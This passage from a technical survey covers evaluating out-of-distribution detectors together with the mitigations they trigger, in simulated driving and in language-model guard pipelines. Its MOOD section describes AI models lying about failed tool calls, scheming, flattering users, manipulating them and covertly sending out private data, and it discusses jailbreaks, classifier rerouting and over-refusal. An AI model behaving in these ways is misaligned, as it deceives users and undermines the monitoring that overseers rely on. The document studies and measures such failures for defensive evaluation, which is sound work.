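A random-alarm arm measures this effect. It uses the real mitigation and the same number of alarms, but at times unrelated to the hazard. These times can come from alarms recorded in another scenario, as long as the hazards occur at different points in the two scenarios. Otherwise the reused alarms would also coincide with the hazards. Suppose 75 of the 100 harms in the example still occur in this arm. Braking at that rate would then prevent 25 harms regardless of timing, and the detector would account for only 20 of the 45 that the pipeline prevents.

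An always-on arm applies the mitigation from the start of every run and shows whether the system needs a detector. This arm is a serious alternative to the pipeline if the mitigation is to drive at 30 km/h instead of 50, but not if it is to stop, because the car would then never move. If the lower speed prevents as much harm as the pipeline and adds little travel time, the developer can lower the speed limit and leave out the detector.

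Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) show in *Dual Stress* why the random-alarm arm matters. They simulated a one-tenth-scale car in crossing traffic. At every step, the car's planner searches for the best path that satisfies a set of safety constraints, and their alarm measures how much those constraints worsen the plan. They compared it with 15 conventional detectors based on measures such as predicted distance and time to collision.

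Of 2,000 test scenarios, 309 ended in a collision that timely braking could have prevented. The new alarm came in time in 213 of these, compared with 146 for the 15 conventional detectors together. In 85 cases, only the new alarm came in time. When the researchers repeated those 85 runs with full braking from the moment of the alarm, the car avoided the collision in 82.

This is direct evidence that braking after these alarms prevents collisions. However, Chahine and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run a comparison in which the car brakes without an alarm, so they can't yet attribute the prevented collisions to the alarm rather than to braking itself. They also repeated only the scenarios that had ended in a collision, so the results don't show how often the same braking would cause a collision.

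In a separate test, the researchers had the alarm trigger different mitigations as the car merged into another lane. When the alarm made the car yield, the car merged safely but gained no extra clearance. When it made the car accelerate, the car drove off the road. The same alarm can therefore be useless or harmful, depending on the mitigation it triggers.

### One monitor and five versions of a driver

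The driving model affects the results of every arm, because its mistakes determine which hazards the monitor has to detect. Terrosi and colleagues test this in their study of lidar-triggered braking by changing the driving model while keeping the monitor the same.

The five versions came from a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error in the CARLA simulator. The researchers created a route from each of 150 starting points in a simulated town. They combined every route with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios for each version. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

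In the replayed runs, the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. The car covers about 28 metres in two seconds at its top speed of 50 km/h. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it would need 16 metres to stop, which leaves about 0.8 seconds for the alarm and the brakes to respond.

The table averages the results over the four levels of traffic.

| Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Hazard coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
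|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.958 | 73.3% | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.603 | 74.5% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.723 | 70.0% | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 70.3% | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.418 | 57.8% | 0.174 |

The monitor made every version safer. Version 5 was the safest driver on its own, but version 2 was the safest when combined with the monitor. The difference was largest in traffic with twice as many vehicles:

| Crashes per 100 km | Version 2 | Version 5 |
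|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 69 | 51 |
| Prevented by the monitor | 52 | 31 |
| Remaining | 17 | 20 |

Harder cases explain the lower coverage, but they don't fully explain why the car became less safe. If training had only removed mistakes that the monitor could correct, the number of remaining crashes would have stayed at 17. It rose to 20, so version 5 must also have made more of the mistakes that the monitor couldn't correct. Terrosi and colleagues show this possibility in a diagram where training removes hazards that the monitor can handle and adds some that it can't.

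With the monitor, version 5 crashed 4% to 18% more often than version 2 across the four levels of traffic. That consistency makes chance a less likely explanation, but the researchers give no confidence intervals. All five versions also come from one training run, so the study doesn't show how often further training would have this effect. The researchers conclude that developers need to reassess the whole system after every change to the network, which they recognise is much more work than testing the network and the monitor separately.

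The published coverage doesn't distinguish hazards that the monitor missed from those it detected too late. An experimental arm with instant braking would separate them. If version 5's coverage rose from about 58% to 75% in that arm, late alarms or slow brakes would be the main problem. If it stayed near 58%, the monitor would need to detect more hazards.

The replay also leaves out accidents caused by needless braking. These accidents could matter more as the driving network improves. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a network might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard in front of other cars. Their results may therefore understate how much training can reduce the safety of the whole car.

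### Replay and closed-loop tests

In a replay, an early alarm cannot change the journey, so the monitor is always tested on the hazard that caused the recorded crash. But the replay also omits any side effects of early alarms, which an evaluator may want to measure.

| Method | What stays the same between arms | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the detector on stored data | The whole run | When alarms come | Every effect of the mitigation |
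| Replay with braking before the crash | Everything until braking begins | Whether the pipeline prevents that crash | Harm and delay from earlier alarms |
| Full closed-loop test | The starting conditions | The overall effect, including side effects | A clear cause for each difference in outcome |

In a closed-loop test, a needless stop might make a car arrive at a crossing just as a cyclist rides out. If they collide, the crash wouldn't have happened without the pipeline, although the stop itself was harmless. Another needless stop may prevent a crash, also by chance. Such coincidences tend to balance out over many runs, but they make individual runs hard to interpret. It therefore makes sense to use replay to find out why a mitigation works or fails, and closed-loop runs to find out whether the whole system is safer.

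Any replay or matched comparison depends on how reliably the simulator reproduces a run. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA can behave differently across two runs of the same configuration. The simulator also doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it created, so two runs with the same settings may contain different traffic. More repetitions help, but they are slow because CARLA tends to run slower than real time. The longest run in that study took over two hours to simulate a few minutes. Four arms and two baselines would require at least six runs for each scenario.

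An evaluator can check for this problem by repeating unmonitored runs and comparing them. Chahine and colleagues did this before their main experiment and found that repeated runs matched bit for bit.

Exact repetition also lets researchers add measurements later. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) studies a safety filter for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The study counts a fallback whenever the filter orders an emergency action, but the original records didn't include the reason. The researchers reran the tests with additional logging, and the car's actions and movements remained identical. The reason matters because a fallback that follows a real hazard needs a different repair from one caused by a failed calculation.

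### A closed-loop comparison of three monitors

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used closed-loop simulation to compare three monitors for UniAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. The simplest is a rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps another road user's predicted path. RiskMonitor-T learns to predict collisions from the planner's internal values, and RiskMonitor-G also uses the relative positions of the planned and predicted paths.

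In each case, the mitigation was to brake the car to a standstill after the first alarm and keep it there until the run ended. Each arm had 1,000 runs with the same random seeds, spread over three types of scenario, in which another road user was stationary, approached from the front or came from the side. The overall crash rate is the mean of the rates for the three types.

| Monitor | AUROC | All crashes | Stationary | Frontal | Side |
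|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.9% | 36.6% | 85.2% | 70.0% |
| Rule | 0.80 | 33.3% | 1.4% | 81.6% | 16.8% |
| RiskMonitor-T | 0.78 | 26.5% | 6.0% | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.87 | 23.7% | 0.6% | 55.6% | 14.8% |

The rule had a slightly higher AUROC than RiskMonitor-T, but more crashes occurred with it. RiskMonitor-G had the highest AUROC and the lowest overall crash rate, but RiskMonitor-T did better in frontal scenarios. The study doesn't isolate the reason, but the other road user approaches fast in those scenarios, so a small difference in timing may determine whether they crash. An ideal-detector arm would show how many of the frontal crashes braking could have prevented.

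Every scenario in this test was safety-critical, so Xiong and colleagues couldn't measure the cost of needless braking under normal conditions. Their main comparison also has no arm in which the braking is always on. Braking from the start might do as well as the monitors in this test, because most unmonitored runs end in a crash and a stopped car never has to move again. The results show that detector-triggered braking can prevent many simulated crashes, but they are weaker evidence that a passenger would be better off with it on an ordinary journey.

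### Paired tests

When two arms use the same scenarios, an evaluator can compare them in pairs. Suppose a pipeline runs through 200 scenarios, of which 40 end in a crash without it and 30 with it:

| | Safe with the pipeline | Crash with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Crash without the pipeline | 15 | 25 |
| Safe without the pipeline | 155 | 5 |

The pipeline prevented 15 crashes and caused 5. The other 180 scenarios ended the same way in both arms, so they don't help to determine which arm is safer. McNemar's test uses only the 20 that changed. If the pipeline had no overall effect, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is twice the probability of getting at least 15 heads in 20 tosses:

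p = 2 × 0.0207 ≈ 0.04

A split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time by chance. A standard test that ignored the pairing would compare 40 crashes in 200 runs with 30 in another 200 and give a p-value of about 0.19. Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and difficult scenarios.

The detector's recall doesn't affect this p-value. The detector may have raised an alarm in all 40 hazardous scenarios (100% recall) or in only the 15 where the pipeline prevented the crash (38% recall), and the pipeline's effect on safety would be the same.

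The net reduction isn't enough to calculate the p-value either. A pipeline that prevented 10 crashes and caused none would also have reduced the total by 10, but its p-value would be about 0.002. An evaluator therefore needs to report both the number of crashes prevented and the number caused. A developer can also use these counts to decide whether to look for harmful alarms.

A small p-value doesn't mean the effect is large. Here, the pipeline reduced the crash rate by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 9.3 points. The test also doesn't account for how severe each crash is, so harm could increase even with a statistically significant reduction in crashes.

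The simple version of the test assumes the scenarios are independent. Fifty runs of the same street with slightly different starting positions aren't independent, because a monitor that fails to recognise one parked bus may fail in all of them. Xiong and colleagues' 1,000 runs per arm came from only 14 recorded scenes. When they compared detection scores, they allowed for this by resampling whole scenes instead of individual images. Even with 28,025 samples, the 95% interval for RiskMonitor-G's AUROC advantage over the rule ran from −0.9 to 14.4 percentage points. They report the crash rates without intervals, but the same method would work for those.

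Matching the scenarios also helps when an experiment has more than two arms. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares six versions of a driving system, including one without a monitor, using identical traffic distributions and fault schedules. It runs each version 108 times and records how often it falls back and how often it wrongly rejects a plan. None of the versions has an ideal component or random alarms, so the design is better suited to ranking complete systems than to explaining why one does better.

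### Finding hazardous scenarios with SiMOOD

All of these comparisons require enough hazardous scenarios, and randomly changing images finds them inefficiently. *SiMOOD*, which argues against testing perception only on fixed datasets, points out that many OOD images cause no failure.

*SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that searches for hazards in CARLA by altering each camera image during a simulated drive. The tool has 15 types of disturbance at different intensities, giving 175 options, which it can also combine. Testing every ordered pair would require 30,450 runs, or about three weeks of continuous simulation at one minute per run. The tool instead searches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the most promising candidates.

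The researchers report that this can reduce the time needed to find a set of hazards by a factor of at least 10 in cases such as simulated emergency braking. In one run, heavy smoke led to a collision with a pedestrian. In another, the object-detection network failed to recognise a fallen tree and the car hit it. Condensation on the camera lens made the network detect an object that wasn't there.

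Some hazards appeared only when the tool combined disturbances. In one example, the network recognised a pedestrian under either of two disturbances alone, but combining them could lead to a hazard even at a lower intensity. Changing the order of the disturbances also altered the images slightly and could change the outcome. A benchmark that tests one disturbance at a time would miss such cases.

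The results cover one type of object-detection network and variations of a single fixed scenario. They show how the car fails without a separate monitor, so they don't measure the benefit of a detector and its mitigation. SiMOOD can supply hazardous scenarios for the four arms, but the share of its runs that end in harm doesn't measure how often such conditions occur on the road.

A set of scenarios chosen for its crashes also contains too few harmless runs to measure needless alarms. Fault-free runs can fill that gap. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) describes an experiment in which a driving network first completed its routes without faults or attacks, in "golden runs", and then repeated the same configurations with the disturbances added. Comparing the two sets of runs shows which crashes the disturbances caused and which would have happened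 anyway. If an evaluator also switches the monitor on during the golden runs, the evaluator can measure how often the monitor interrupts a drive that was going well.

Choosing scenarios because they crashed creates another problem if the simulator doesn't repeat itself exactly. Suppose a search finds 100 scenarios that each ended in a crash, but each would crash in only half of its runs. If an evaluator runs them again with a monitor that does nothing, about 50 will end safely. The monitor will appear to have prevented 50 crashes and caused none, and McNemar's test will give a tiny p-value. To avoid this, the evaluator has to rerun the unmonitored arm after the search and compare the pipeline only with the new results.

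## What happens after a language model's input is flagged

A language model's pipeline can respond to a flagged input in more ways than a car's can. It can decline the request, answer part of it or send it to another model, and a few seconds' delay usually does no harm. The detector is often a guard model, a separate classifier that reads the conversation and estimates whether it is unsafe. An OOD detector can run alongside the guard model.

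### Five responses

| Response | Safe and useful outcome | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Someone planning harm gets no help, and anyone else learns what to change | The request was harmless and the user gets nothing |
| Answer more cautiously | The answer omits the dangerous part and helps with the rest | The harmful content follows a disclaimer, or the answer is worse without the user knowing |
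| Pass to another model | The second model answers safely and well | It makes the same mistake, answers badly or also refuses |
| Ask the user | The reply makes clear what the user needs | The question was unnecessary, or the user lies |
| Send to a reviewer | A person decides correctly and in time | The decision is late or wrong |

Refusing works well when the answer itself would cause the harm, but less well when the user needs a warning, for example when a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.

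An evaluation that scores only harm can't distinguish a refusal from a useful, cautious answer. *HiRoute* (2026), which presents a method of tuning the prompts that steer a model, grades each answer as safe or unsafe, then grades the safe ones for helpfulness. In its examples, the original model may give harmful instructions after a disclaimer, a single general safety prompt tends to produce a generic refusal, and the full method gives specific advice on protection. Another language model did the grading, and the researchers checked only 20 answers by hand.

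A cautious response can also mislead users if they aren't told about it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) describes a safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that made the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, without telling users. They may then rely on a poor answer. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists this kind of work among the topics that produce a labelled refusal.

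Asking the user helps only if the user has the missing information. Anthropic lets people turn off automatic switching between models, so that a flag pauses the conversation and they can edit their message. But the classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The user may therefore have to edit their message when the problem is in a web page.

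Reviewing a flagged request can also affect the user's other requests. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and its safeguards occasionally flag legitimate security research. A false alarm can therefore block other harmless work until the review ends, which takes longer when there is a queue.

### The MOOD benchmark

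In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether OOD detectors help guard models recognise unforeseen failures. Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out certain known failures.

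The MOOD benchmark has seven test sets of failures that are missing from the guard model's training data. In two, the model deceives the user about its use of tools. The others contain insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery, attempts to control the user, and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training. In one example, a tool call fails and the model says it succeeded. Every tool call in the training data had worked, so the guard model rated the conversation safe.

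The two most successful OOD detectors measure different things. Perplexity measures how improbable the words of a conversation are, on average, to a language model trained on safe conversations. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the guard model's internal activations are from those it produces on safe conversations. The researchers combined the scores as follows:

Combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

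They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The last column covers ordinary safe conversations translated into Swahili.

| Monitor | Average recall on the seven failures | Alarms on safe Swahili conversations |
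|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The gain of about 7 percentage points came with an alarm on almost every Swahili conversation. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data reduced its alarms to 7.6% of Swahili conversations without lowering average recall. This fix needs few examples, but it only works for harmless inputs that a developer has already noticed.

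A developer could also get most of the gain by lowering the guard model's threshold. When the guard model alone flagged 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, its recall rose to 44.1%.

The most striking claim in the study is that OOD detection increased recall more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. This is true of one of the two model families tested:

| Model family | Small guard model | Small guard model with both detectors | Large guard model |
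|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 32 billion parameters) | 29.3% | 36.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 (2 and 27 billion parameters) | 29.5% | 34.8% | 40.4% |

For Qwen2.5, the detectors added 7.4 percentage points and the larger model added 6.7. For Gemma 2, the larger model added about twice as much as the detectors, even though the researchers suspect their training settings didn't suit the larger model. OOD detection looks like a useful addition to a guard model, but these results don't show that it can reliably replace a larger guard model.

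The averages also combine very different detection rates for different kinds of failure. With both detectors, the Gemma 2 9B monitor caught 70.0% of the jailbreaks and 89.7% of the attempts to control the user, but less than 3% of the insecure code and of each kind of tool deception.

Feng and colleagues mention blocking the answer or reporting the conversation to the developer after an alarm, but they did not test these or any other response. Their results are therefore evidence about d, not s. The difference matters especially for hidden tool calls, some of which send a user's private data to a third party. An alarm on the finished conversation would count as correct even though the data had already been sent. To prevent this harm, the monitor would have to check each tool call before it ran.

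### Equal recall with different outcomes

In this invented example, a service receives 10,000 requests, and its main model would give harmful answers to 200 of them. In 100 of these, a tool fails and the model reports success. In the other 100, the user describes a dangerous plan and the model praises it.

The mitigation passes flagged requests to an older model from the same developer. The older model makes the same false claim in 80% of the tool failures but praises only 10% of the dangerous plans. Detectors E and F each flag 120 of the 200 hazardous requests.

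| | Detector E | Detector F |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failures flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Dangerous plans flagged | 30 | 90 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| Harms if the system refuses every flagged request | 80 | 80 |
| Harms if the second model answers them | 155 | 113 |

With refusals, only the 80 missed requests lead to harm. With the second model, detector E leaves another 72 harms from tool failures and 3 from dangerous plans, while detector F leaves 24 and 9. The chance s that the mitigation works after a correct alarm is therefore 37.5% for E and 72.5% for F.

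Refusing flagged requests also blocks harmless ones, so it isn't automatically better than passing them to a second model. Suppose each detector flags 98 harmless requests, and the second model handles 80% of them well and does no harm on the rest. Passing flagged requests on instead of refusing them then completes about 78 more harmless tasks, but causes 75 additional harms with detector E and 33 with detector F.

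Knowing why an input was flagged would help the system choose a response. After a tool failure, it could show the user the tool's error message, while the second model could still answer questions about dangerous plans. Anthropic's default setting chooses the second model based on the category its classifier reports. An OOD score only indicates that something is unfamiliar, which makes the choice harder.

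The MOOD detectors also differ in what they catch. With perplexity, the monitor caught 58.6% of the extreme flattery and 0.1% of the hidden tool calls. With Mahalanobis distance, it caught 53.8% and 8.5%. Nobody has run a second model on these conversations, so it's unclear which detector would prevent more harm. A first test could send the second model all the hazardous requests, as in the ideal-detector arm described earlier.

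### Abstention tests

Abstention benchmarks measure whether a model declines to answer when it should. The model has to recognise the problem and respond correctly, so these tests cover more of the exchange than MOOD does.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models would abstain, or decline to answer, on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details and false premises. Additional training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and reduced it even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, increased abstention but didn't solve the problem. These results are from June 2025, so they don't show how often current models abstain.

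*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail to abstain from unsolvable problems even though their internal states distinguish these from solvable ones. Poor detection may therefore not be the cause of this failure, in which case a better detector would add little unless it also changed the answer.

Abstentions are also hard to grade. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as an abstention if it admits not knowing, expresses high uncertainty or points out a fault in the question, so a bare "I don't know" gets the same grade as a useful correction of a false premise. *EARS* (2026) adds that benchmarks usually define what is answerable within a fixed task, and that artificially altered questions may not resemble real requests. It also describes work that trains models to ask a clarifying question instead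 of guessing, which could turn some abstentions into completed tasks.

Some tests also score abstentions. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. By Chow's rule, a model scored this way should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is far too low for advice on drug doses, though it may suit a quiz.

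Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows that this score can be similar for models that abstain and err at different rates. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score of 0.57 was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. A user who especially needs to avoid wrong answers might still clearly prefer the older model.

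### Passing requests to a second model

Some developers already reroute flagged requests in their products. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company may send requests that look like risky cybersecurity work to GPT-5.2, an older model. Anthropic does something similar and has tested its detector together with the action it triggers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an audit in which one AI model plays the user and another scores the conversation for harmful behaviour. Anthropic ran the audit on Opus 5 with and without its safety classifiers, which can block a conversation or pass it to Opus 4.8. Several scores got worse with the classifiers on, including the one for help with prohibited cyberattacks. Anthropic says this happened because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, which is less well aligned (it behaves less as its developer intends) and was more willing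 to help.

Anthropic still considers the full system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable, so its help would be less dangerous. This is plausible, but the audit can't confirm it. Anthropic acknowledges that at such low scores, the measures for cyberattacks and chemical weapons largely reflect how willing a model is to help, not how much its help would achieve. A better test would measure how much someone could accomplish with each system's answers.

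The September audit of Fable 5.1 also found slightly worse results on several measures when other models took over. However, Mythos 5.1, which ran without the cybersecurity classifiers, scored slightly higher for helping with prohibited attacks than Fable 5.1, which ran with them. Anthropic attributes the difference to the missing classifiers, so the classifiers may prevent some harm even if the model that takes over is imperfect.

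The Opus 5 card also provides evidence about task completion from FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult computing, science and engineering tasks. Anthropic ran each task five times, and Opus 4.8 took over when the classifiers flagged a request.

| Main model | Requests flagged | Attempts with a flagged request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |

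Opus 4.8 scored 18.7% on its own. If it also scored 18.7% on the flagged attempts, Fable 5 must have scored about 39% on the rest, and the switches lowered its overall score by about 5 percentage points. The same calculation gives a loss of about 1 point for Opus 5. These are rough estimates, because the flagged tasks may have been unusually hard or easy, and the main model may have done part of the work before the switch. Running the benchmark with the classifiers off would measure the loss directly.

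The tasks are ordinary technical problems, so these alarms probably prevented little or no harm, but the loss could still affect which model a customer chooses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no classifiers and scored 37.5%, above Fable 5's actual score but slightly below the estimate for Fable 5's unflagged attempts.

### Wrongful refusals and delays

Over-refusal tests measure how often a model declines harmless requests, usually ones on sensitive topics. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely declined them. But an over-refusal test of the model alone doesn't count harmless requests that classifiers block. Anthropic expects the classifiers on Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless uses while it works on their false positive rate. They block fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

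Counting blocked requests can also understate the harm from false alarms. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. When developers use automatic fallback, the system usually sends later requests in that conversation straight to the model that took over, for about an hour. One needless alarm can therefore reduce the quality of many answers, much as one needless stop kept the simulated car parked for the rest of its run. Evaluators should score whole conversations to measure this effect.

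Switching models also takes time. If the first model declines before producing any text, the user waits for that attempt and then for the second model to start answering. OpenAI warns some users that additional safety checks can cause delays, and offers a faster model that may handle complex requests less well. A user who accepts gets a faster but possibly worse answer, so an evaluation needs to record both delay and answer quality.

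If the second model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, Anthropic's system returns the original refusal. This is safe when the request is dangerous, but a surge of false alarms can use up the second model's capacity, so that harmless requests are refused instead of getting a slightly worse answer.

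## From test results to a claim about deployment

A test fixes how often each kind of OOD event occurs. After deployment, these frequencies depend on the weather, the roads and other people, and developers rarely know them in advance. A pipeline's benefit can therefore change even if every component works as it did in the test.

### The mix of events

Suppose a robotaxi's tests cover two kinds of event, fog and unfamiliar objects on the road. With pipeline G switched on, 2% of fog events and 20% of object events still end in harm. The overall figure is an average, weighted by each kind's share of events:

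Residual harm = share of fog × 2% + share of objects × 20%

If 90% of the events are fog, G's residual harm is 1.8% + 2% = 3.8%. In an even mix, it is 1% + 10% = 11%. The table compares G with pipeline H, whose residual harm is 6% for both kinds of event.

| Share of events with unfamiliar objects | Residual harm with G | Residual harm with H |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6% |
| 22% | about 6% | 6% |
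| 50% | 11% | 6% |
| 100% | 20% | 6% |

G is safer as long as objects make up less than about 22% of events. A developer can work this out only if the evaluator reports results for each kind of event separately, because a single average of 3.8% would not show that G's advantage depends on the mix of events.

Hodge and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often and how far a system will operate outside the conditions it was designed for. They also note that a detector's performance depends heavily on which OOD samples the evaluator chooses. It therefore makes sense to report results for a range of plausible input mixes, including the worst one.

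Published detection scores show the same dependence. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* compares 15 detectors on simulated agents. In LunarLander, a detector based on time-series features had an AUROC of 0.940 when a fault shuffled some of the sensor readings in time, but only 0.514 when the readings arrived late. A detector based on errors in predicting the next state scored 0.898 and 0.688 on the same two faults. In an even mix, the prediction-error detector has the higher average (0.79 compared with 0.73). If 90% of the faults are shuffled readings, the time-series detector does slightly better (0.90 compared with 0.88).

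A test can use a different mix of events from the one expected in deployment, because the evaluator can weight the results by the expected mix afterwards. If 90% of 1,000 test events are fog, only 100 involve objects, and 20 harms among those give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29% for the harm rate. With 500 events of each kind and the same observed harm rate, the interval for objects narrows to about 17% to 24%.

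Reweighting assumes that the harm rate within each kind stays the same, which may be false if fog is thicker in service than in the test. Splitting the results by severity helps. In the same comparison, the new detector's AUROC, averaged over the four main kinds of fault, was 0.096 higher than PEDM's for the weakest faults but only about 0.01 to 0.02 higher for the strongest.

### Testing on unfamiliar kinds of event

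A pipeline can also do well because its developers tuned it to the events in the test. Suppose the events are fog, glare, sensor noise, a dirty lens and unfamiliar objects. To check for this problem, the team can tune the pipeline on four kinds of event, test it on the fifth, and repeat until it has tested on each kind once. Tuning includes every choice that depends on results, such as the threshold and the fallback. The team should treat similar events as one kind, because a detector tuned on fog is practically tuned on haze too. If the team changes the pipeline after seeing its results on glare, glare no longer counts as unseen.

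This is a fairer test of how the pipeline handles surprises, but the team still chose all five kinds. Five is also a small sample. If residual harm is 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 30%, the average of about 9% is a poor guide to residual harm from a sixth kind.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* recommends testing on unseen families of faults, because later developers could overfit their detectors to the faults it publishes. Its experiment addresses other causes of inflated results. In a pilot, the researchers used one trained agent and compared each detector's scores after a fault with its earlier scores in the same run. A detector given the agent's commanded action appeared to have an AUROC 0.09 higher than a version without it.

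For the main experiment, the researchers trained ten agents in each of six environments and compared scores at matched times. The gain fell to 0.010 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.011), which was still statistically significant but about a ninth of its apparent size. Because the researchers changed both the number of agents and the comparison, it's unclear how much each contributed to the drop.

They also set the severity of each fault based on its effect on the agent's data before they ran any detector, so they could not pick severities that suited their own method. This left them with fewer test cases, because 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment failed the check. Only four kinds of fault passed in all six environments.

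Another control changed their explanation of why the detector worked. The detector compares how probable each movement is forwards and backwards in time. A version that used only the forward direction raised alarms 2.2 steps earlier on average, and its AUROC was not significantly different, so they recommend that version. None of these alarms triggered a mitigation. Similar mistakes could inflate a pipeline's measured reduction in harm, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

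### How many runs a low harm rate needs

Even a test with the right mix can be too short. If the true harm rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately:

p = 3/n

After 300 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still be 1%. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without harm. If one of n runs ends in harm, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/n.

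Testing the two terms of the harm formula separately can reduce this number. Suppose one run in 1,000 is hazardous, and the pipeline prevents harm in all 300 hazardous tests. It then fails in at most about 1% of hazardous runs, so these contribute at most 1 harm per 100,000 runs. Suppose also that needless alarms occur in 1% of the other runs, and the developer observes 3,000 such alarms without any harm. This limits q to about 0.1% and adds at most 1 more harm per 100,000 runs.

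These 3,300 tests support a total limit of 2 in 100,000. It would take 150,000 ordinary runs to support the same limit. However, the calculation assumes that the frequencies of hazards and needless alarms are known and that the staged hazards resemble real ones. The confidence that both bounds hold is only 90%.

The rule applies to the number of independent runs. In the experiment with ten agents per environment, the researchers counted each agent as one observation because its episodes shared the same behaviour and fitted detectors. Suppose 300 driving runs come from 10 streets, and the pipeline either always or never fails on a given street. There are only 10 observations, so the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%.

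A developer who repairs a failure can't simply remove it from the count. The repaired pipeline needs a new series of runs.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can supply hazards that are too rare or dangerous to stage, and repeat each one with the pipeline switched off. More simulated runs give a more precise estimate of the harm rate in the simulator, but they don't reduce any error caused by differences between the simulator and the road.

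Suppose a pipeline completes 300,000 simulated runs without harm. The developer repeats 60 randomly chosen scenarios on a test track, and all 60 end safely. By the same rule, up to 5% of the scenarios could still end in harm on the track. The 300,000 runs support a limit of 1 in 100,000 only if the developer has other evidence that the simulator is accurate.

The paper on the ten-agent experiment acknowledges that its simulations leave out real sensor noise, worn hardware and faults that occur together. Simulation also can't be used to measure how often fog occurs in a city, which has to be estimated from weather records and data collected in service.

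### Conformal guarantees when conditions change

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone derived their conformal limit on missed alarms for the taxiing aircraft by assuming that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally probable.

This assumption fails when a new kind of fault appears in service. If the limit on the chance of a miss is 5% and one fault in ten in service is of a kind that was missing from calibration, the detector might miss all of those, so the chance of a miss could be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

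The limit on missed faults can also fail when the same kinds of fault occur in different proportions, because it applies to the average over the calibration mix. Suppose fog causes 90% of the calibration faults and unfamiliar objects cause the rest. A detector that catches every fog fault but misses half of the object faults misses 5% of faults overall. If the two causes were equally common in deployment, the same detector would miss 25%.

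To guard against this, a developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of fault. The kind of fault isn't known during operation, so the system has to use the most sensitive of these thresholds. The limit then holds for any mix of the calibrated kinds, as long as the faults within each kind stay similar. This approach causes more needless alarms, and a limit of 5% requires at least about 20 calibration runs for each kind.

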